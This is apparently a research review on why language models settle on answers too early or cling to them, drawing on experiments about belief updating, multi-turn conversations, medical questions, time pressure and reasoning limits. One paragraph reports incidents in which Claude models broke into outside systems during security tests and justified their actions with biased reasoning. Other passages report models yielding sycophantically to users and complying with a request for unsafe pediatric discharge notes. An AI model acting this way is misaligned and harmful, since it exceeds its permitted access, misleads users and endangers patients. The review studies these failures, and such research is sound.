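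The experiment doesn't compare models before and after reward training, so it can't show where the circuit came from. Its unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows or facts missing from a supplied text, and none has more than one plausible reading. The measure would also misclassify the best response to many ambiguous requests, because "which" is not among the 17 abstaining words. A model about to ask "Which film do you mean?" would count as committing to an answer.

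## Keeping an early answer when new evidence arrives

An early answer does little harm if the model drops it when better information arrives. A model that freezes keeps the answer anyway, but freezing is hard to prove because keeping an answer is often right. A fair test starts with a model that has committed to an answer, adds evidence of known strength, and compares how far the model revises its answer with how far the evidence warrants revising it.

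In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle game that makes this comparison exact. A player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. In 95 per cent of games the key is the right tool, but each attempt with it fails by chance a fifth of the time. In the other 5 per cent the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. The key is five times as likely to fail if the lock has changed, so each failure multiplies the odds of a changed lock by five. Those odds start at 1 to 19, so the probability of a changed lock rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three.

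If π is the probability that the lock has changed, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice when π is above 0.44. Trying the key again after one failure is sensible, and switching to the hammer that early is overreacting. A player who still prefers the key after three failures is freezing.

Outside such games, the strength of the evidence is usually unknown. *Martingale Score* (2025) avoids this problem by using a property of Bayesian reasoning, which is that the starting belief should not predict the direction of an update. A model that starts at 70 per cent confidence and reliably ends higher should have started higher. The paper uses the term "belief entrenchment" for confidence that tends to move further toward whatever the model already favoured. The measure needs many questions, and it can't show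 that any one change of confidence was wrong.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One conversation opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, or three if the melting is ignored.

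All 15 models did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole, by 39 per cent on average. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95 per cent of their original performance.

Models scored lowest when they answered early. On the code and maths tasks, they averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when their first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. They did worse after answering early despite having more chances to get it right, since a wrong answer didn't end the conversation. This doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures, because some hard problems may also invite hasty answers. But correct programs from these conversations were 27 per cent longer than correct programs from full instructions,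 which suggests that the models kept adding to old attempts instead of starting again.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation itself. The user revealed the pieces as before, then repeated all of them in one last message. GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this reminder, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 when the same pieces came in a single message with no conversation before them. The last two conditions gave the model the same information, so the earlier exchange, including the model's own attempts, lowered its score by about 14 points.

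Some of the results don't look like freezing. In a summarising task where the user supplied new documents at every turn, 20 per cent of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8 per cent to documents from the second and third turns. The models favoured the beginning and end of the conversation, whereas a model that only kept its first impression would have neglected the end too.

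Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes an early 2026 retest by Laban's team in which the loss fell from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, from about 14 points out of 100 for OpenAI's Luna to 22 for Qwen. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models could use retrieved documents, and the best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, still lost 5.4 points on average.

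Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can do the tasks but fail because they misread what the user wants. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews much of the same work and suggests that models may rely too heavily on their earlier mistakes. These explanations are compatible, since a model has to misread a request before it can rely on that misreading.

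### A model's own answer and an adviser's

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran an experiment that meets all the requirements of a fair test. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that adviser was, and let it choose again. The adviser was fictitious, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. Suppose the model is 80 per cent sure, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right falls to

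(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so it should become less sure but keep its answer.

In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". It changed its mind in 13.1 per cent of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. Even when the adviser offered no opinion, and so no new evidence, a visible answer left the model about 21 percentage points too confident. Copying doesn't explain this, because on a trivial task the model usually changed its "own" answer when the researchers had swapped in a wrong one.

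The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. The model should have given more weight to another model's answer than to its own, because another model's answer carries some independent information, while its own only repeats information it already had.

This is probably the best evidence of freezing in a language model, but the same model also overreacted to criticism. With its first answer hidden, it changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have when the adviser disagreed, and by about the right amount when the adviser agreed. When it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, freezing and overreaction largely cancelled out. It was then only about 9 points overconfident, so it would have looked nearly rational in a test of that condition alone.

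Other evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output that they catch in other people's, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error prompted corrections. One word is unlikely to remove a preference for keeping an answer, so the likelier explanation seems to be that models have a habit of continuing from what they have already written. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten recent models notes on a fruitless search, presented either as the model's own or as a previous assistant's. The attribution made no detectable difference to whether the models tried another approach, though search notes commit a model to less than an answer does.

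### The order of evidence and the pull of dead ends

Xiao and Yu wrote short documents about invented people and events, so that agents had to search instead of relying on memory. In one experiment they swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and one a wrong answer. In another, the agent began with a record of ten fruitless searches or an equally long record of neutral ones. In a third, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table gives the harm in percentage points:

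| Model | Wrong result first: more wrong answers | Fruitless searches: fewer changes of approach | Wrong suggestion: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
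| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

The order of the results could matter through either seizing (settling on an answer early) or freezing (keeping it despite new evidence), and the models seem to differ. When the wrong result came first, Opus 5 went wrong by stopping early. It gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the document supporting the right one, and in 43 per cent of the runs where it didn't. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of runs even after opening that document. When the agents received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

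The fruitless searches are a cleaner test of persistence. Qwen3-Next changed its approach in every run without a history, in 87 per cent of runs after neutral searches, and in 23.5 per cent of runs after fruitless ones. Most other models showed the same effect much more weakly.

If one tendency caused both effects, the models most swayed by the first result should also be the slowest to leave a dead end, but the rank correlation between those two columns is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the results show no sign of a shared tendency. Roets likewise found no link between seizing and freezing in his students.

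Models that only have to state a probability tend to change it too much. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 published results, and tracked how each result changed the stated probability. They compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. Every model overreacted, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and an open Qwen model moved its estimates about eight times as far as the outcomes justified. Some models gave extra weight to early results, but the effect was small. Among the models the researchers had trained themselves, the largest such effect changed the odds by about 26 per cent.

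*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found a more consistent order effect. When models received balanced evidence for and against an existing belief, they were more likely to keep it if the supporting evidence came first. The paper also found that paraphrases of one document could persuade a model almost as well as separate documents, so an apparent overreaction to new evidence may sometimes be a reaction to repetition.

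### Giving way to users

Language models often give in when users argue with them, though freezing should make them harder to persuade. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when this makes answers less accurate. Laban and Hayashi cite a 2023 experiment by Laban, Murakhovs'ka and others in which asking models "Are you sure?" made them perform worse. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a tentative wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of both GPT-5.6 models by more than 40 points but did not lower that of three of the Claude models. The suggestion came before the model had an answer, so following it is closer to seizing. The suggestion also changed what the models looked for, and Luna's searches turned up evidence against it 55.5 points less often.

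*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models in medical dialogues where the user kept making wrong suggestions. Larger models could mostly keep a correct answer, but they struggled to keep abstaining. Abandoning "I can't tell" for a user's suggestion while defending a definite answer is closer to the human pattern than plain sycophancy is. Kruglanski's mock jurors, when exposed to noise, were easy to persuade only until they had formed an opinion. The models may also just have more information about the questions they can answer, which would give them good reason to resist.

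Whether a model that yields to users can still be freezing depends on what it is resisting. The jurors under noise resisted a person who argued with them, whereas models often give way. But models, like the jurors, tend to give extra weight to a position they have already taken. Kumaran and colleagues likewise propose two separate mechanisms, since sycophancy can't explain why seeing its own answer makes a model more confident, and attachment to that answer can't explain why the model overweights disagreement. The human pattern seems to carry over only in part. A better test would present the same fact as either a user's remark or a search result, both before and after the model had committed to an answer.

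In one case from real systems, the new evidence came from the models' surroundings, and there was no user to please. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The instructions had incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access, and the models tended to discount signs that their surroundings were real. Separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were much more likely to recognise those signs when shown them without the earlier context. This looks like freezing, although that is an interpretation. Anthropic describes the reasoning as biased toward justifying what the models were doing, which in Kruglanski's terms would be a need for a particular answer rather than for any answer.

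### What training does to changes of mind

No study here traces freezing in a leading model to one stage of training. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, and adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduced it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the oversensitivity to criticism, but they didn't compare models with and without that training.

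Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared the same models before and after reward, on a very small scale. They trained models from scratch on nine million puzzle games, played by a program that switched tools as often as the probabilities warranted. The models learned to do the same, giving the hammer a 22 per cent chance after the key failed once and 56 per cent after it failed twice. After the researchers rewarded the models for winning, these figures became 10 and 77 per cent. Reward thus made the models favour the tool more likely to win more strongly, whether that meant keeping the key or switching to the hammer.

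The result reversed when the original games rarely showed anyone switching from the key to the hammer. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to use it, and reward training cut its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. The models almost never tried the hammer, while the key kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch, so the barrier was a shortage of successful examples.

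They also tried single decisions from the game on four public versions of OLMo 3 7B, from the base model to the finished assistant. Post-training made the model more likely to switch after one failure. The finished model switched 74 per cent of the time for the most familiar rules and 95 per cent for the least familiar. With one attempt left, switching after one failure is the better choice only if the player starts out at least 14 per cent sure that the rule has changed, so post-training may have made this model too quick to switch.

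Training can also correct errors in both directions. Igoe and colleagues rewarded the Qwen model for accurate probabilities, and its updates became nearly the right size. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to an instruction given in pieces as they would to the whole instruction, and the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. Neither result shows what caused the original errors. *Self-Correction Bench* links the blind spot it reports to training data with few examples of error correction, which is consistent with the results for the puzzle models, whose training examples seldom showed a player switching.

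## Urgency, threat and limited thinking time

Deadlines and threats tend to make people want closure more. A language model can face similar conditions when a request describes an emergency, when a prompt states a deadline or applies pressure, or when a developer limits how many tokens the model can use for reasoning. The first two change only the text the model reads, while a token limit reduces the computation it can do. Each condition needs a separate test, because a model could respond to one and not to the others.

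### Medical questions without a right option

Handler and colleagues tested five models on medical questions between November 2025 and April 2026. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, but they chose an option on 55 to 81 per cent of the altered MedQA questions and 53 to 82 per cent of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

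These questions include all the patient's details and the user has nothing to add, so they are not ambiguous in the usual sense. The model has to detect that the answer it would give isn't on the list. Some of its choices may be defensible, since exams often ask for the best option, and the second-best treatment may still be reasonable when the best one is not listed.

The open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use. They consist of 861 conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the marking criteria, and 191 adversarial requests that physicians designed to draw out unsafe answers. On average, the models closed prematurely on 30 per cent of the conversations and 78 per cent of the adversarial requests. The prompt may have contributed to these rates, because it asked for a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response".

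Handler and colleagues then added a safety instruction. For multiple-choice questions, it told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the open-ended tests, it told them to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. The table gives the rates of premature closure before and after this change, in per cent:

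| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial requests | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

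The safety instruction lowered every rate of premature closure, and its drawbacks were mostly small. Grok 3 became less accurate on the unaltered multiple-choice questions, but the other four models lost only one percentage point on average. In HealthBench conversations that contained enough information, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere only 3.5 per cent of the time with either prompt. Even with the instruction, however, every model closed prematurely on more than half of the adversarial requests.

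### Are models more careful in emergencies?

Physicians had marked 181 of the HealthBench conversations as missing context but low-risk, and 180 as missing context and possibly urgent. With the original prompt, the models closed prematurely on 73 to 96 per cent of the low-risk conversations but only 5 to 36 per cent of the urgent ones. The low-risk conversations made up about a fifth of the set but more than half of the premature closures. If urgency affected models as it affects people, the urgent conversations would have had the higher rate. Handler and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to recognise signs of danger better than it teaches them to recognise missing information.

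However, the two rates measure different things, because another model judged the replies using different criteria for each category. A reply to a low-risk question counted as premature closure if it answered without seeking clarification. A reply to an urgent question counted if it gave advice without appropriately directing the patient to care. "Go to the emergency department now" would therefore pass in an urgent conversation even if the model being tested had asked nothing.

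If a patient describes crushing chest pain, the best advice may be to go to hospital at once, whatever they say next, so asking a question would only delay care. By the value-of-information rule that Dong and colleagues use, that early answer isn't premature. But a model biased toward quick, definite answers might give the same advice. We can't tell from the published rates whether the models took the missing details into account or just reacted to alarming words.

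In most urgent cases the models recommended care, which counts against a tendency to settle on just any answer, because reassuring the patient would also have provided one. The pattern looks more like a learned rule that danger signs call for a doctor. In Kruglanski's terms, this is closer to a need for specific closure than for nonspecific closure.

The results with the safety instruction are inconclusive, because it told the models to do what the judge checked for in urgent cases. Grok 3's rate on those cases fell from 19.6 to 6.1 per cent, but the model may simply have been following the instruction. A low-risk conversation raises a similar doubt. A patient described recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 first gave a long list of possible causes with interim advice. With the safety instruction, it mentioned causes briefly, recommended seeing a healthcare provider and explained when to seek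 emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75, although the published description of the new reply doesn't mention any question to the patient.

Danger signs also don't reliably make models cautious when the user asks for something unsafe. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but still complied, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The study has no matching requests without danger signs, so we can't tell whether the signs made the models any more careful.

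A better test would use cases in which one missing detail determines whether the patient needs emergency care or can stay at home. It would vary only how urgent the message sounds and count the clarifying questions the model asks in each version. Until someone runs such a test, Handler and colleagues' contrast is weak evidence that models reverse the human pattern.

### Asking a model to hurry

Telling a model that the user is in a hurry seems to shorten its answers with little effect on accuracy. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave six open models 2,017 questions with and without lines such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With these lines, answers were on average 10.6 per cent shorter on common-sense questions, 8.4 per cent shorter on grade-school maths and 5.5 per cent shorter on hard science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the first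 two sets and rose slightly for most models on the third. All the questions had answers, so the experiment can't show whether hurry makes models less likely to ask for clarification or abstain.

A request to speed up can do more harm if it arrives while the model is reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted a message such as "Please answer faster" while open models were partway through reasoning about maths and programming problems. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems, but on hard ones some models ended their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent, and panic accounted for as much as 80 per cent of the loss.

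Shortening their reasoning is the closest these models came to human seizing under time pressure, because they could have continued and usually needed to. Not every model did this, and Magistral barely shortened its reasoning. The models had also been told to be quick, so they may have been obeying the user too literally. Hurrying because of an instruction doesn't imply a desire for closure, even in people.

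Raising the stakes should have the opposite effect, since fear of being wrong usually lowers people's need for closure. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested people and models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. People took about 13 per cent longer on questions worth more points than on questions with no stated value. Small reasoning models also wrote about 290 more tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions when the prompt said the task was very important. But that prompt also asked for detailed reasoning, and the comparison covers only length, so it doesn't show that the models became more willing to abstain.

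Experiments with emotional pressure have also had mixed results. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with a simulated user who kept pushing an answer. The models adopted the answer in 15.0 per cent of cases when the user only repeated it, and in 13.2 per cent when the user added emotional appeals. Emotional appeals therefore did not add to the effect of repetition. Most models that adopted the answer did so after the first push.

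*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) did find an effect on impatience, measured by how steeply a model discounts later rewards. A higher discount rate means a stronger preference for a smaller reward now. In seven models, pressure wording multiplied the rate by 2.8 in a new conversation and by 12.6 when it followed an earlier answer. The paper attributes most of the larger effect to the conversation itself, because a model may take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A scenario that described strain without mentioning pressure had almost no effect once the researchers removed runs in which a model gave the same letter every time.

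Results from a single wording are also unreliable, because a different wording may produce a large effect, a small one or none. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models with a standard pressure prompt and 12 alternative wordings. The models' answers collapsed less often with the alternatives, by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. For one model, the collapse rate ranged from 22 points below the standard prompt's rate to 8 points above it, depending on the wording.

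### Limiting the reasoning itself

Actually limiting a model's reasoning often has the opposite effect to putting people under time pressure. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and forced it to answer. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable maths and science problems. But it didn't abstain more often on grade-school problems that lacked their context, and it abstained less often on another set of unanswerable maths problems. A distilled version of DeepSeek R1 showed the same trend. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, where users can set only a general level of reasoning effort.

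Models given the least room to think often abstained at least as readily as those given the most. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewarded definite answers, so a model that reasons for longer would have more chances to reach one. A simpler possibility is that a model that runs out of tokens often has no answer to give, so it abstains. Both explanations could be true.

The limit also didn't cover the final answer, where the models could write up to 4,000 more tokens. Wu and colleagues found that models often continue reasoning there. When the researchers cut off the reasoning early on hard problems, final answers became up to ten times longer. In programming tasks, some models kept reasoning in their code comments. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after such a cut-off, nearly half of one small Qwen model's answers contained signs of further reasoning.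 A token limit that covers only the official reasoning therefore understates how much thinking a model has done.

In most later studies, more reasoning didn't make models more likely to abstain. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on difficult factual questions. On one set, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points when its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the increase was 25 points, and 95 per cent of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

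The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how this happens. In one case, it first wrote that someone had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. When the model reasoned for longer, its wrong answers also first appeared earlier, on average 17 per cent of the way through its reasoning instead of 46 per cent. It settled on an idea early and used the extra time to justify it. This resembles freezing, but it resulted from having more time to think.

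However, Grok-3 mini and a distilled DeepSeek model gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they abstained more. These questions also concern unknown facts rather than ambiguity.

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) asked seven models questions that nobody can settle, such as whether remote work in rich countries will pass a certain level by 2030. The models had to answer directly, reason in about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or reason without a limit. A good answer mostly meant recognising that the question was undetermined. Longer reasoning lowered the estimated share of good answers by 17.3 percentage points, with no such loss on questions that had definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, weaker in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. However, a forecaster who says "no" after careful thought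 has not necessarily closed the question too early, so some of the loss may reflect how the benchmark defines a good answer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used questions closer to ambiguity, many of them maths problems with one fact removed. Recent open reasoning models abstained less reliably on these than versions of the same models without reasoning training, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. A mention of the missing information usually appeared in the first quarter of the reasoning, which then continued. People took about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones.

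The researchers then trained models to stop sooner. Suppose the reasoning has n sentences and first mentions the missing information in sentence k. The reward was

0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention. A model that finds the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and then abstains earns 0.625, and one that stops at sentence 5 earns 1. The training shortened reasoning by 44 per cent and improved abstention, at a cost of 3 points of accuracy on answerable questions.

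The paper's title attributes this improvement to efficient reasoning, but rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention while barely shortening the reasoning. About 60 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable, so practice at abstaining may have mattered more than shorter reasoning. Long reasoning and poor abstention often occur together, but long reasoning does not necessarily cause poor abstention.

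### Deadlines without a clock

A deadline in a prompt can fail to affect a model because the model can't tell how much time has passed. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a GPT-5.1 chat model negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The simulation timed each message as if it were spoken at ordinary speed. When the models were given the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also gave the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. When the limit was instead five to nine turns, which a model can count in the conversation, they reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations.

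The models were therefore able to make a deal but didn't adapt to a deadline they had to track for themselves. In later tests, repeating the original time limit at every turn didn't consistently help, and telling the models to estimate the elapsed time helped some models and hurt others. Updates on the remaining time made the models over six times as likely to accept a given offer. This looks like human urgency, but it isn't premature closure, because accepting a decent offer before time runs out is sensible.

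A model can fail to settle on an answer even when it has no time left to continue. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulated a laboratory where Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept a sample, reject it or continue working on it. The prompt gave the cut-off time and the length of each action, so the model could work out that it had no time to continue. Without reasoning, its choices scored an average of 0.268 points below the best possible ones, and 0.189 of that came from asking to continue when it should have accepted. When the model reasoned first, that part fell to 0.043. In a separate test of Haiku and Claude Opus 5.5, stating the actual deadline instead of a 60-second one changed the value of the answers that arrived on time by at most 0.02 points, although an effect of up to about 0.05 could have gone undetected.

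A real deadline can also make a model look hasty without changing its behaviour, because it filters out the slower answers. Barazandeh and colleagues recorded Haiku's answers with reasoning enabled, then calculated which would have met a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Only 45 per cent would have, and nearly all of those had involved no reasoning. The answers that would have met the deadline averaged 0.05 points, compared with 0.25 for the late ones.

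When people face a deadline, they know that time is short and also have less time to think. A language model can face either condition alone. A prompt can state a deadline without reducing the model's computation, or the model's reasoning can be cut off without a warning that could make it hurry. Wang and colleagues combined the two conditions in a game where an agent had to find a bomb and every token of reasoning used up time on a visible countdown. Two of the four models clearly shortened their reasoning as time ran out, though this was also a sensible response.

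The closest parallel to the human effect of time pressure is therefore the panic that some models show when told to hurry through a hard problem. Limiting a model's reasoning generally doesn't have the same effect, and often preserves or improves abstention. The medical results can't show whether threat leads to premature closure until researchers apply the same definition of it to urgent and ordinary cases.

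## Explanations other than reward

A model can learn to answer too soon without any reward for doing so. One Mistral model rarely asked clarifying questions even before preference training, and Tülu 3's abstention on questions with missing context fell most sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining, imitation of text in which people seldom ask questions, failure to notice ambiguity, and model size could each contribute. Any of these could operate alongside reward, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they would lead to different behavior than reward would.

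### Pretraining on text with many continuations

In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) call a context ambiguous if many different tokens could follow it. For example, "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable after "the cat sat on the". They argue that the more continuations a context has, the harder it is for a network to learn their probabilities.

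Their toy model covers only the last step of a language model, which turns a list of h numbers representing the context into probabilities for d possible tokens. Each context has k equally likely continuations. The number of contexts that this step can store is proportional to

hd / k,

so a context with ten continuations uses about ten times as much capacity as a context with one. The list also needs at least 2k numbers to represent every possible set of k continuations exactly. Learning takes longer too. After a long training time t, the remaining error is about

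k(d − k) / (td),

which is close to k/t when the vocabulary is large. Training text also shows only one continuation at a time, which adds noise whenever k is above 1.

To test this on transformers, the design behind most language models, the researchers needed text whose true probabilities they knew, so they counted which words followed each pair of words in a collection of short stories and generated new training text from those counts. Among equally common word pairs, a small transformer made worse predictions for those with more possible next words. The researchers found the same trend in natural text when they compared a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the 13-billion-parameter version, both before post-training. That result is less certain because they used the larger model's imperfect predictions in place of the true probabilities.

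The curse does not explain premature closure well. The small transformer mistakenly gave some probability to words that never followed the pair, so its predictions were too spread out, whereas a model that closes prematurely considers too few possibilities. The *Jungle Book* question also has only two main readings, and the curse is mild when k is 2.

Even when a model spreads its probabilities across several answers, the method used to generate text can still produce only one of them. Suppose a model gives Johansson a probability of 55 per cent and Holloway 45 per cent. Every user will get Johansson if the software always picks the most likely answer, but nearly half will get Holloway if it samples from the probabilities. If pretraining alone is responsible, repeated sampling should therefore reveal the other reading, whereas the reward account predicts that training will have concentrated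 the probabilities on one. Nakkiran and colleagues' repeated samples fit the reward account better, because the base models were well calibrated and a preference-trained one was not, but their questions were not ambiguous.

### Why a base model guesses at rare facts

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. In the simple form of their theorem, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong.

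The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items that a sample contains exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next item will be completely new. When a new person's birthday comes up, the model has no pattern to help it, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It could avoid the error by always writing "I don't know", but then it would be a poor predictor of text in which people do state birthdays. The theorem therefore depends on calibration. If s is the share of facts seen once and δ is a measure of miscalibration, the error rate is at least

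s − 2/364 − δ,

minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With s at 0.20 and δ at zero, the bound is about 0.195. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the model learns to abstain only about as often as the text does.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucinations rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples halved hallucinations in some cases but also made the model less calibrated, as expected from the theorem.

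Unlike the reward account, the theorem predicts that errors arise before a model receives any reward, and it links them to how often a fact appears in the training data. It doesn't predict that a model will settle on one answer. In an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' work, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different dates in three attempts, answering each time without having settled on one. The theorem also assumes one correct answer per question, so it doesn't cover requests with several readings. It doesn't explain why errors survive post-training either, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to scoring.

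### Imitating people who seldom ask

The author of an encyclopedia article can't ask readers what they mean, so training text of this kind contains few clarifying questions. Conversations contain more, but still not many. Shaikh and colleagues searched two open training sets for questions from the assistant. In one of them, a set of example conversations called UltraChat, only 11.8 per cent of the samples contained any question, and only some of those questions were clarifying ones.

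The other preference dataset, UltraFeedback, also supports the reward account. Questions appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. As the Mistral model trained on these preferences, the places where it asked clarifying questions matched less and less with the places where people had asked them, with a correlation of −0.78 between training time and agreement. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such trend. But the model asked so few clarifying questions that the estimates of agreement are very imprecise.

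People often act on an ambiguous instruction instead of asking about it. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 Minecraft dialogues in which an "architect" tells a "builder" what to make. Clarifying questions made up 3.1 per cent of the utterances, and they almost never concerned an ambiguous "this" or "that". In one dialogue, the architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed which block that was, and the architect replied, "not the one you just placed".

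Guessing was reasonable in these dialogues because the architect was watching and could correct a mistake at once. Many of the ambiguous references, such as "that" in "that's perfect", were also harmless. A model that imitates such dialogues could learn to guess without learning that guessing is safe only when someone is there to correct mistakes.

However, when the researchers gave language models the same conversations, the models asked about ambiguous references more often than people had. For example, a model responded to "the previous one" by offering two possible meanings and asking which was right. People asked more about the task itself, such as whether a pattern would repeat. Simple copying of human habits can't explain this difference.

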